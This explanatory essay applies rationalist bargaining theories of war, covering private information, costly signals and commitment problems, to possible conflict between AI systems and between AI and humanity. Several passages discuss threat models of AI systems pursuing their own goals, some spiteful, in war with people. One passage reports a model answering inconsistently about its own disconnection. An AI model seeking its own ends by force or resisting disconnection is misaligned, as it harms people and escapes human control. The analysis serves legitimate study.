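# Bargaining Theories of War, Their Psychological Critics, and Conflict Between AI Systems

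## Why war is a puzzle and how bargaining models describe it

Bargaining theories of war treat armed conflict as a failed negotiation. They try to explain why two parties who want the same territory, resource or policy fight over it instead of dividing it by agreement. Political scientists developed these theories for states, which they assumed have consistent aims and estimate the odds sensibly. Psychologists and many historians object to these assumptions and explain wars by misjudgment, overconfidence, fear, anger and loyalty to one's own group. Researchers who study advanced AI now use bargaining theories to work out whether AI systems might fight one another or people. Some causes of human war may apply unchanged to AI systems, and others not at all.

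### The puzzle

Writers on AI conflict have adopted the political scientist James Fearon's formulation of the problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, and it ends with some new division of whatever the two sides fought over. If they had agreed on that division beforehand, both the winner and the loser would have been better off, because they would have avoided the losses from fighting. War is therefore what economists call inefficient ex post, meaning that, looking back from its end, some other available outcome would have been better for everyone involved. Fearon asked what stops rivals who can foresee this from striking the deal ex ante, before the fighting starts. Later writers call this the inefficiency puzzle. Fearon noted that economists have studied in much the same way why lawsuits reach court, at great expense to both parties.

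Fearon sorted the existing explanations for war into three groups. Leaders may be irrational, and so neglect the costs of war or misunderstand how their actions will bring it about. Leaders may enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Or leaders may weigh the costs and risks properly and fight anyway. Fearon analysed only the third. He said the other two mattered too, but held that nobody can judge how much irrationality or bad domestic politics contributes to war until they know what would happen without them.

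Slantchev (2005), in *Causes of War*, a lecture for students of international relations, defends the same choice on different grounds. Fully rational actors are the most likely to find a way out of a destructive fight, so goodwill and better communication will not remove a cause of war that affects even them. This is a good reason to study such causes, but it does not show that they produced any particular war, and Slantchev grants that real wars also involve bad judgment and heated feelings.

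### The costly lottery and the bargaining range

Fearon's model has two states, A and B, and a disputed issue that he represents as a line from 0 to 1. The position x on the line can stand for the share of a territory that A controls. In the simplest version a settlement at x is worth x to A and 1 − x to B. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and costs B an amount c_B, whoever wins. The value of war to each side is then:

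- for A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A, which is p − c_A
- for B: 1 − p − c_B

Fearon calls war on these terms a costly lottery. The two values are the sides' reservation values, the worst settlements each would accept instead of fighting. A prefers any x above p − c_A to war. B prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 1 − p − c_B, which means any x below p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer every settlement between p − c_A and p + c_B to war, and this interval is called the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so it exists as long as fighting costs something.

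The odds of victory determine where the range lies but, except near the ends of the line, not how wide it is. A lopsided military balance is therefore no obstacle to peace in this model. The weaker side gets a worse deal, but still one it prefers to fighting.

Fearon gives the example of a game in which two players divide 100 dollars. They can keep whatever split they agree on, or each can pay 20 dollars to go to war for an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each player. Neither will accept less than this reservation value, but any split that gives each more than 30 dollars leaves both better off than fighting. The range between the two reservation values is 40 dollars wide, which equals the combined cost of the war.

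The costs in the model are relative to the value of the stake. Two states that have little to gain from beating each other have a high c_A and c_B even if neither expects much damage. A state that cares intensely about the issue has a low c. The cost terms therefore reflect resolve, the willingness to bear the costs of fighting over a given stake, which is why a resolved state can get better terms than it would through military strength alone.

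### Answers that leave the puzzle standing

One familiar explanation for war is anarchy, meaning that no authority above states enforces agreements between them. Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1959 that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it." Fearon agreed that nothing stops states from using force. But war harms both sides, and the absence of a world police force does not by itself explain why two states would fight instead of accepting a settlement they both prefer. To explain war by anarchy, one has to identify a specific bargain that anarchy prevents.

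Bruce Bueno de Mesquita formalised another explanation in *The War Trap* (1981), which is that war breaks out when both sides expect to gain from it. But both sides can expect to gain from war and still do better by settling, as a numerical example from Slantchev shows. A and B dispute territory worth 10 billion dollars. A has a 65 percent chance of winning and would spend 2 billion on the war; B has a 35 percent chance and would spend 1 billion. A's expected profit from war is 6.5 − 2 = 4.5 billion and B's is 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 billion. These profits add up to 7 billion, so if the rivals divide the territory without fighting, they have another 3 billion to share. Splitting that 3 billion evenly gives A territory worth 6 billion and B territory worth 4 billion. A gets half a billion less than the 6.5 billion its odds alone would give it, because fighting would cost it more than it would cost B.

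Fearon argues that wars leaders chose as a worthwhile gamble are no easier to explain than wars they stumbled into. Historians often distinguish these "wanted" and "unwanted" wars and regard the wanted ones as easy to explain. But a gamble can be better than the status quo and still be worse for both sides than a bargain they could have struck. Fearon explains the failure to strike such a bargain by private information that each side has reason to misrepresent, promises that one side would later gain by breaking, and, with much less conviction, stakes that nobody can divide.

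### What the model assumes

Fearon thought his assumptions mild. Several of them matter a good deal once the actors are not states, or not calm ones.

There must be one true probability that A wins, and both sides must know this, even if their estimates differ. When the estimates differ enough, the sides can't see the range of deals that are better for both than war. If both players of the 100-dollar game feel certain of victory, each values war at 80 dollars, and no split of the 100 dollars gives each of them 80.

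The actors must not enjoy risk. Someone who is averse to risk prefers half the prize for certain to an even chance of all or nothing, which makes war less attractive, so a bargaining range exists between two such actors even if fighting costs nothing. A taste for risk makes war more attractive and can eliminate the range. Suppose each player in the 100-dollar game values a share of the pot at its square, so that half the pot is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. At even odds, and with a cost equal to a fifth of the pot's full value, war is worth 0.3 of that full value to each player. Each would need a guaranteed share of about 55 dollars to do as well without fighting, and the pot is too small to give both that much. Fearon compared a leader of this kind to a compulsive gambler and doubted that there had been many, with Hitler as a possible exception.

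The stake has to be divisible, so that some feasible settlement falls inside the bargaining range. Each side also has to be a unitary actor, with one set of preferences and one decision-maker. Fearon conceded in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would have been a more accurate but cumbersome name for his subject.

The costs of war must be positive for both sides, which rules out actors who like fighting for its own sake. Slantchev sets such actors aside because people generally find war abhorrent, but the matter is less settled for machines. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers agents that value harm to their opponent, or that would rather punish an opponent indefinitely than accept a settlement other than their preferred one. He thinks the extreme cases, in which conflict costs such an agent nothing, are unlikely. Milder spite still matters because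 it offsets part of the cost of war. This narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, so other problems can more easily cause bargaining to break down.

Clifton also points out that Fearon assumed, without saying so, that the parties will coordinate on an efficient outcome when one is available. Fearon's model shows that acceptable settlements exist, but rationality alone does not guarantee that the two sides will pick the same one. If two drivers are heading towards each other, it can be rational for both to keep going if each thinks the other is likely enough to swerve. Similarly, two sides in a dispute may make binding demands that add up to more than the whole stake, even though each side's demand was reasonable given what it expected of the other.

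### What conflict between AI systems can mean

Writers on AI use the word "conflict" for at least three different situations, and some define it more strictly than others.

In the most ordinary case, AI agents act for owners whose interests clash. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a setting where the parties' aims partly overlap and partly diverge. An outcome is off that frontier if some change would make one party better off without hurting another. The definition covers wars, lawsuits and the depletion of a shared fishery. Agents that faithfully serve rival owners take on their rivalry, so Hammond and colleagues conclude that aligning every agent with its user is not enough to prevent conflict. They add that AI could also help settle disputes by searching more possible deals or monitoring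 agreements.

AI systems might instead pursue goals of their own. Clifton has this case in mind, and he is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. Like Fearon, he defines costly conflict as ex post inefficiency, and he acknowledges that this definition does not single out the catastrophic cases. The definition also does not measure harm to human interests. A conflict that ruins things people value might do very little harm to the AI systems by their own standards, in which case its inefficiency would give them no reason to avoid it.

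Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* defines war as a large-scale, violent and sustained conflict that the parties fight for some goal. This is a far more demanding standard than the one Hammond and colleagues' emptied fishery meets. The AI side could be one very capable agent, a swarm of identical copies, or a corporation or government made up of different systems. Goldstein uses a slightly different lottery, in which war destroys a fraction d of the prize. With even odds and a fifth of the prize destroyed, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original prize from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 0.4. He limits the analysis to AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity, because a vastly stronger party would lose almost nothing in winning. In Fearon's notation, if A is that party, p approaches 1 and c_A approaches 0, so A's reservation value approaches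 the whole stake and almost nothing is left to bargain over.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, lists three conditions for bargaining theory to apply. The parties must be able to have distinct preferences, each must be able to affect how well the other does, and the division between them must depend on what each would get if cooperation stopped. The parties don't have to hold formal negotiations, and an AI system can be one of them whether or not it has an inner life, as long as it behaves as though it pursues goals. If an AI system stays a tool with no goals of its own, the party to the bargain is whoever controls it.

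Mohseni also points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed. When one side can inflict heavy losses on the other, that guarantee can fall below what the weaker side had before the two met. A peaceful settlement in the model can therefore be very bad for the weaker side, which the comparison of war with peace tends to hide.

### Rational is not the same as intelligent

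In this literature, a rational actor has consistent preferences over outcomes and picks the option with the highest expected value, given its beliefs. Fearon adds a strict condition on those beliefs, taken from the economist John Harsanyi, that two rational actors with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win. Two analysts who read the same files but disagree because the problem is too complicated are only boundedly rational, meaning that they are limited in how well they can reason. Fearon excludes wars that result from such disagreement from his theory. The definition places no limits on an actor's goals, which may be monstrous or trivial.

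Being good at hard tasks, which is what people usually mean by intelligence, doesn't guarantee consistent preferences. A system could prove difficult theorems and still prefer peace to concessions, concessions to war, and war to peace. Such a system has no reservation value, so the bargaining range has no limit on its side. Clifton uses "rational and intelligent" to mean maximising expected value, and Goldstein assumes that both sides will by and large act rationally. These are modelling choices, and whether actual AI systems fit them is an empirical question.

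The evidence so far comes from language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and it conflicts. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and counted preference cycles of the kind just described. Larger models had fewer cycles, and the rate was below 1 percent in the largest. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also found that more capable models have more consistent preferences, but part of that trend may reflect weak models that favour whichever option comes first or last. On tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, excluding models with a strong position bias weakened the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles to a statistically insignificant −0.25.

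Other tests found models' preferences less coherent. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the details of the statements that models compared, to test whether their choices followed from values that extend to new cases. With reasoning switched on, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3 percent for coherence, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored only 58.6 percent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examined whether the inconsistencies could be random noise around a single ranking. If they were, a model that usually picks X over Y and Y over Z should pick X over Z at least as often as it makes the more consistent of those two choices. Every model tested violated this rule significantly on every dataset, and no single ranking with independent noise could account for the pattern. This is a bigger problem for bargaining theory than noise would be, because it suggests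 that one model can behave like several actors with different priorities.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a different kind of consistency by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30. They split the errors into bias, a tendency to go wrong in the same way, and variance, a tendency to go wrong differently each time. Variance made up a larger share of the errors when models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, less consistent errors on the hardest. The frontier models in the study, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, date from 2025, and most of the tasks had correct answers, so the results bear only indirectly on preferences over war and peace. In a more relevant example from the transcripts, Sonnet 4 was asked about its own disconnection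 and responded differently in nearly every sample. An agent that unstable could accept an offer in one run and reject it in the next, so its opponent would have no fixed reservation value to bargain against.

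## Private information and the incentive to misrepresent it

Two sides may have fixed reservation values and still not know each other's, because each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that its rival does not. This private information can make risking war the best choice for an actor who reasons without error.

### A demand that B may refuse

Fearon showed this with a game in which A makes a single move, taking a share x of the disputed territory, and B then either accepts this or goes to war. Both sides agree on p, A's chance of winning, but A does not know c_B, B's cost of fighting. Fearon's proof covers a broad family of beliefs A might have about c_B. In the simplest case, A thinks c_B is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and C.

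B fights if its cost is below x − p, because it then does better in a war than under A's demand. The chance of this is (x − p)/C. A gets p − c_A if B fights and x if B gives way, so the demand is worth on average:

(x − p)/C × (p − c_A) + [1 − (x − p)/C] × x

A bigger demand gets A more if B accepts it, but B is less likely to accept. A's best demand is x = p + (C − c_A)/2, and B then fights with probability (1 − c_A/C)/2.

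Suppose the odds are even (p = 0.5), C is 0.4 and A's own cost is 0.1. A's best demand is then 0.65. B fights if its cost is below 0.15, which happens 37.5 percent of the time. A could avoid any risk of war by demanding 0.5, which B would accept however low its cost. But demanding 0.65 is worth about 0.556 to A on average, so A takes that risk for an expected gain of less than 6 percent of the stake.

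A bargaining range still exists when this war breaks out. If B's cost is 0.1, both sides would have preferred any settlement between 0.4 and 0.6 to fighting. A demanded 0.65 because it could not tell this B from one that would have accepted.

The risk of war depends on A's cost relative to C, the highest cost that B might have, and not on the odds of victory. As A's cost falls towards zero, the risk rises towards one half. If A's cost is C or more, A demands only p and there is no war. In this model, war can occur even though the two sides agree completely about their relative strength. Fearon used this result to correct the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who had written that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength.

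The model is harsher than most diplomacy because A cannot lower its demand after B refuses. Fearon mentions in a footnote that he obtained similar results with more elaborate bargaining.

### Why A cannot simply ask

In Fearon's model, B cannot remove A's uncertainty just by telling A its cost. Fearon added an opening stage in which B may announce anything about its interests and intentions, and he proved that A makes the same demand whatever B says and that the risk of war stays the same. Such an announcement is cheap talk, a statement that binds no one and does not itself change either side's payoffs. Suppose A demanded 0.55 from a B that promised to fight and 0.65 from a B that did not. A B with a cost of 0.3 would give in to either demand, but it would rather lose 0.55, so it would promise to fight, as would every other B. A would learn nothing from the promise and would go back to demanding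 0.65.

His proof assumes that A does not pick at random among several demands. He suspected that the result holds without this restriction but could not prove it. Talk can carry information in other settings, for example when the parties expect to meet in similar disputes often enough that a reputation is worth protecting.

True warnings failed for this reason in the crisis of July 1914. German leaders had secretly endorsed Austria's plan to crush Serbia and had to guess whether Russia would fight. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Russia would have had reason to give the same warning even if it meant to stand aside, and the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." On 26 July the German ambassador in London began to report that Britain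 might join the war on the side of France and Russia. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg worried that the British and French thought Germany's own warnings were a bluff and were bluffing in return.

Bethmann also had reason to hide how firmly Germany backed Austria. Revealing it would make Germany look like the aggressor, which might lose him the support of the Social Democrats at home and harden British opinion. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war and pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany could no longer back down easily.

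### Signals that cost something

A rival can believe a signal if sending it involves a sacrifice or risk that a less resolved state would not accept. Fearon lists five common signals of this kind: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign land, and making promises that voters will punish a leader for breaking. The last already departs from the assumption that a state is a unitary actor, since it requires a leader who answers to someone else.

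An act that raises the danger of war makes a particularly good signal, because a resolved state fears war less and will take steps that a bluffing state would not dare to take. But both kinds of state may then end up closer to war than if neither had tried to prove anything. Suppose the odds are even and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, so that the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Both leaders mobilise, and each would now lose another 0.1 in public standing by accepting any compromise. A now needs more than 0.5 to prefer a settlement to war, and B will not concede as much as 0.5, so there is no longer a settlement that both prefer to war.

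A state can use war itself to signal its strength or resolve. A small nation may fight a war it expects to lose so that others will think it hard to subjugate, and Fearon gives the Finns and the Chechens as examples. Some writers similarly explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam as attempts to stop other states from concluding that the United States would not honour distant commitments. A rising power may also fight to show that it is stronger than others realise.

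### Can two optimists go to war?

A state can misjudge its rival's strength as well as its resolve. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. These probabilities add up to far more than one, a situation that political scientists call mutual optimism. Fearon traces much of the disagreement to private information. Japan had much better intelligence on Russian forces in the region than Russia had on Japan's, and Japanese leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their army.

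Most historians believe that the Japanese would have compromised if Russia had too, so they had good reason to correct Russia's view of Japan's military strength. But the Russians would not have believed a mere announcement about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

Scholars dispute whether fully rational leaders could stay in this position. An opponent's willingness to fight suggests that it has grounds for confidence, which should make a rational leader less confident. Fey and Ramsay (2007) formalized this argument in *Mutual Optimism and War*. They assumed that everyone knows war is inefficient, that war occurs only if both sides prefer it to a negotiated settlement, and that both sides can tell when war is about to begin. Under these conditions, they proved, mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational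 actors.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied that Fey and Ramsay's proof leaves out the two mechanisms that link optimism to war, which are costly signalling and the trade-off between risk and return in the demand model. They also disagree with Fey and Ramsay's assumption that war occurs only if both sides choose it. Under that assumption, either side can keep the peace by declining to fight, so it can hold an opponent to a settlement that the opponent considers worse than war.

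A variant of the demand model shows how private information can lead to war. Suppose B is either strong, with a 70 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 30 percent chance, and war costs each side 0.1. A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is strong, so A puts its own chance of winning at 62 percent. If B is strong, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.32. A can demand 0.4, which both types would accept, or 0.8, which only a weak B would accept. The larger demand is worth 0.68 to A on average, so A makes it, and a strong B refuses and fights.

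A learns from the refusal that B is strong. It lowers its estimate of its own chances to 30 percent, so the two estimates now add up to exactly one and A no longer wants war. If war requires both sides to agree, as Fey and Ramsay assume, A could decline to fight, and B would be stuck with a settlement worth 0.2 when war would be worth 0.6. If either side can start a war alone, as Slantchev and Tarar assume, B attacks. Their assumption fits most wars better, since one side is usually enough to start one. Slantchev and Tarar found that once they relaxed the requirement that both sides agree, war occurred with positive probability if there was enough optimism.

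Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, then examined models in which either side can start a war, and argued that even there mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war. The examples in this section support both claims. In the first demand model, both sides hold the same view of the odds, and B still fights 37.5 percent of the time. In the second, if A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B is strong, A puts its own chance of winning at 42 percent. A strong B puts its own chance at 70 percent, so the two sides are still mutually optimistic. But demanding 0.8 is now worth only 0.38 to A, less than the 0.4 it can get safely, so A makes the safe demand and there is no war.

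The remaining disagreement is mostly about what counts as an explanation. Optimism can lead a rational actor to make a risky demand, as Slantchev and Tarar argue, but whether it does depends on the costs of war and on what each side could gain by demanding more.

Fearon himself doubted that private information about strength explains many wars. If it did, leaders in a crisis would lower their estimate of their own chances of winning when an opponent refused to back down. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders very often revise their view of an opponent's resolve. He suspected that bounded rationality causes more disagreements about strength than private information does.

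### What AI systems could show each other

Some forecasts of AI conflict rest on information failures like these, which might be severe for AI systems. Clifton points out that a very complex system's willingness to fight may have no short description. An opponent might have to run computationally demanding simulations of the system in many hypothetical situations to learn how willing it is to fight, and still could not be sure that the information it had received was real. But an AI system, unlike a state, could copy itself and let a rival examine the copy.

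If inspection were easy and harmless, it might solve much of the problem. A strong B in the example above would allow inspection, because A would then demand 0.4 instead of 0.8. A would conclude that any B that refused was weak. Economists call this unraveling. When each side can prove what it knows, those with good news prove it, and others infer that those who stay silent have bad news. Unraveling can fail if disclosure is expensive, or if a silent party may have been unable to prove what it knows.

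Inspection can also fail to prevent war when it reveals too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example from Slantchev and Tarar in which one country is unsure of the other's strength. In the adapted version, the second country also has a weak point in one of two places. If the first country had to guess which, it would not risk a sneak attack, because the loss from a wrong guess is greater than the gain from a right one. But inspectors measuring the second country's army would also find the weak point. If the second country is strong, it therefore refuses the inspection, and war follows.

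DiGiovanni and Clifton propose letting each party disclose its private information conditionally. Each submits a device, such as a computer program, that reads the other parties' devices and then determines what the party reveals and how it acts. If every party submits the expected device, they all share their private information and carry out an agreed plan. If one party submits a different device, the others reveal nothing to it and act together to hold down its payoff. In the war example, the strong country would open itself to inspection only if its rival's device ruled out an attack on the weak point.

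They proved that this arrangement can support, in equilibrium, every feasible outcome that gives each party at least what it could expect while the others punished it in this way. Some of these outcomes waste nothing. In earlier work on commitment devices by Françoise Forges, players could not prove what they knew, so an agreement also had to give nobody a reason to lie. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that this requirement can rule out every efficient bargain. Verified disclosure makes the requirement unnecessary, because a party that reveals its private information cannot falsify it.

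Two programs that each wait to see what the other will do could wait forever. The simplest solution is for a program to cooperate only with particular programs that it recognises, but it would then punish one that behaves identically but is written differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program instead simulates its opponent, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) outlines. With a small probability ε, the program stops at once and carries out the agreed plan. Otherwise, it simulates each opponent one step back, then follows the plan if the opponent did and punishes the opponent if not. The same chance of stopping applies inside every nested simulation, so the chain eventually ends. The resulting equilibrium is slightly weaker, because a party might still gain by deviating, but only by a small amount.

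DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on cooperation and state that current systems lack the abilities it requires. The parties must be able to read each other's devices, prove what they disclose and bind themselves to what the devices decide. They must also start from the same probabilities for what each might privately know. The theorem also covers wasteful outcomes as long as each party gets its minimum, so it shows that peace is possible but not that the parties will choose it. Two AI systems with devices built for different agreements would punish each other.

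Clifton also warns that AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can design transparent successors or examine a rival's inner workings. Even a system that could design such a successor might hesitate if the redesign took long enough to leave it dangerously behind. He adds that partial progress could make things worse, because an actor whose commitments have become more credible may make more threats. But an efficient equilibrium always exists if conditional disclosure is possible, so Clifton concludes that any failure to disclose must then come from technical obstacles rather than a lack of incentive.

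### How language models bargain when values are private

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how people and machines choose between bold and safe offers. Three players each began with ten chips of every colour in the game. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player's value for every other colour was drawn at random between 10 cents and one dollar. The players took turns proposing trades, nine in all, and could see each other's chips and past offers but not each other's values. Each of the 216 human participants played two games and kept the winnings from one.

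The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent weighs how much it would gain from a trade against the chance that someone will accept, much as A does in Fearon's model. After each acceptance or refusal, it discards guesses about the others' values that no longer fit. The table shows what share of the largest possible joint gain each kind of group achieved on average.

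| Players | 2 colours | 3 colours | 4 colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The Bayesian agents' lead over humans was statistically significant with three and four colours but not with two. They gained this lead by making demanding offers, which other players often refused. In the three-colour game, proposers gained an average of $3.17 per accepted trade among Bayesian agents, $1.21 among humans and $0.44 among GPT-4o agents. Humans tended to swap equal numbers of chips, while GPT-4o gave away about 1.8 chips for each one it received in its accepted trades. Some of GPT-4o's offers would have lost it money, although it was instructed to propose only profitable trades.

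In this game, the agents closest to the rational actor of bargaining theory ran the greatest risk of refusal but still did best as a group. After a refusal, they lost only a turn and could try again with a better idea of what others would accept, whereas in Fearon's model a refusal means war. The game also didn't allow free conversation, so no agent could bluff, and each group contained only one kind of player. Qian and colleagues warn that a more aggressive opponent could exploit the models' generosity.

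The two main models date from 2024, and later ones may be less ready to concede. Qian and colleagues suggest that this readiness comes partly from training on cooperative dialogue. Different training can have the opposite effect. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment in which Lewis and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results. The agent failed to reach agreement with people more often than a model that imitated human negotiators. Developers who train AI systems to get the best terms may therefore also train them to take a larger risk of no deal.

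## Commitment problems and indivisible stakes

Two rivals can know each other's strength and resolve exactly and still go to war. There may be a settlement that both prefer to fighting, but if one of them would later gain by breaking it, the other has little reason to accept it. This is a commitment problem, and it explains specifically how anarchy can cause war, which Fearon found that older theories had not done. He described three situations where it arises: the balance of power is about to shift, attacking first brings a large advantage, or the disputed object is itself a source of power. In all three, he assumed that neither side has private information and that their motives never change. The problem can arise without either side suspecting the other of greed, because each can work out what the other will have reason to do.

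### War to forestall a shift in power

Fearon considered the familiar explanation for preventive war incomplete. It holds that a declining state attacks a rising one because it expects the rising state to attack it later. But war will still be costly later, so the rising state should still prefer a bargain, and in the meantime it could offer concessions to keep the peace. Fearon extended his model to infinitely many periods to find out when such concessions fail.

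In each period, A takes a share x of a stake worth 1, and B either accepts this or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole stake from then on. Both sides value each period at a fraction δ of the one before, so holding the whole stake forever is worth 1/(1 − δ). A's chance of winning rises from p₁ in the first period to p₂ in the second and stays there.

From the second period on, war is worth (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c_B to B. A will leave B that much and no more, so it demands:

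x₂ = p₂ + c_B(1 − δ)

In the first period, the most A can do for B is to demand nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + δ(1 − x₂)/(1 − δ) to B, while an immediate war is worth (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c_B. If we multiply both values by 1 − δ and put in A's demand, B prefers war when:

1 − p₁ − c_B(1 − δ) > 1 − δp₂ − δc_B(1 − δ)

This simplifies to Fearon's condition for preventive war:

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

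The table compares a large shift in power with a small one. In both cases A starts with a 30 percent chance of winning, δ is 0.9 and war costs B 0.5, or half of what the stake yields in one period.

| | A's chance rises to 0.7 | A's chance rises to 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| δp₂ − p₁ | 0.33 | −0.003 |
| c_B(1 − δ)² | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| A's demand from the second period on | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Most that peace can be worth to B | 3.25 | 6.58 |
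| Value to B of war at once | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Result | War | Peace |

Even with the small shift, A has to leave B at least 92 percent of the stake in the first period to prevent an attack. With the large shift, B will lose so much in every later period that one period's whole stake cannot make up for it.

In the case of the large shift, there is a bargain that both sides would prefer to war. If A took only 0.3 of the stake in every period, B would get 7 in total instead of 6.5, and A would get 3 instead of 3 minus its cost of war. But B knows that from the second period on, A could take 0.75 without provoking a war, so B attacks in the first. B has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight in the second period instead of giving in to larger demands, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would not need to attack in the first.

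In this model, B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, not an invasion. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have considerable leverage over American policy.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would act more aggressively in the Balkans and destabilize Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but such a promise was so clearly unenforceable that proposing it was pointless. But German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, so Fearon concludes that fear of Russian growth made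 Germany more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war by itself.

A rising state can avoid a preventive attack by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensation this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains, and sometimes did.

### The advantage of striking first

Fearon illustrates the problem of first strikes with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings often make cooperation possible because each side can punish the other for cheating, but they don't help here because the one who is cheated is killed and can't retaliate.

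Suppose A wins with probability p_f if it strikes first and p_s if B does. A will hold back only if its share x is more than p_f − c_A, and B only if x is less than p_s + c_B. Some division satisfies both if:

p_f − p_s < c_A + c_B

A peaceful division is therefore possible only if the advantage of striking first is smaller than the combined cost of the war. If war costs each side 0.1 and A's chance of winning is 55 percent when it strikes first and 45 percent when B does, the bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.45 to 0.55. With no first-strike advantage and even odds, it would run from 0.4 to 0.6. If A's chances are 65 and 35 percent, A will attack unless its share is more than 0.55, and B will attack unless A's share is less than 0.45, so no division is safe. Both sides would still prefer an even split to a war in which they attacked at the same moment, which would be worth 0.4 to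 each.

Other advantages of attacking have different effects. If attacking takes fewer lives and resources than defending but does not improve the odds of winning, the bargaining range narrows, though according to Fearon there is no commitment problem. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, states that care most about survival may become less willing to fight.

Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often remove every safe bargain. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same military technology. They began to worry about who would strike first late in the crisis, and they also saw political disadvantages in being the attacker. Fearon thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and so make other problems worse. In 1914, the narrower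 range meant that a few costly signals were enough to commit both sides to war.

### Concessions that make the next demand stronger

Territory can be a source of military power as well as something to fight over. Suppose A would rather fight than accept its present share of a territory worth 1, but would be satisfied with one more hill. Each side has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 0.1 by fighting, so fighting now is worth 0.4 to B. If the hill raises A's chance of winning to 75 percent, A will afterwards refuse any settlement that gives it less than 0.65. B could then keep at most 0.35, so it does better to fight now, even though both sides might have preferred a peace in which A took the hill and demanded nothing more.

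Fearon thinks a commitment problem may help to explain the Winter War of 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad, and the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. The two sides could not agree because Stalin could not bind himself to stop there, although the islands may have looked like something neither side could compromise on.

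This mechanism requires quite special conditions because, as Fearon notes, even the smallest possible transfer must cause a sudden, large change in the odds. If the two sides can divide the land finely enough, they can keep adjusting the balance as they trade it.

### Powell's common mechanism

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that the same mechanism operates in preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over sources of power. In each case, a large shift in power can lead to war if it happens fast enough relative to what the two sides save by not fighting.

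The large-shift example shows why. The whole stake, held forever, is worth 10. B can get 6.5 by attacking now. If A also loses 0.5 by fighting, A can get 6.5 by going to war in the next period, which is worth 5.85 today. These two amounts add up to 12.35, so no peaceful division of 10 can give both sides as much as they could get by force. With the small shift, the amounts add up to only 9.02, which leaves something to bargain over.

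The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. In Fearon's model, with the same costs and δ, A's chance of winning can rise from 0.3 to 0.7 without a war if the rise is spread over eight periods in suitable steps. A would have to give B nearly everything in the early periods, but B would never do better by attacking.

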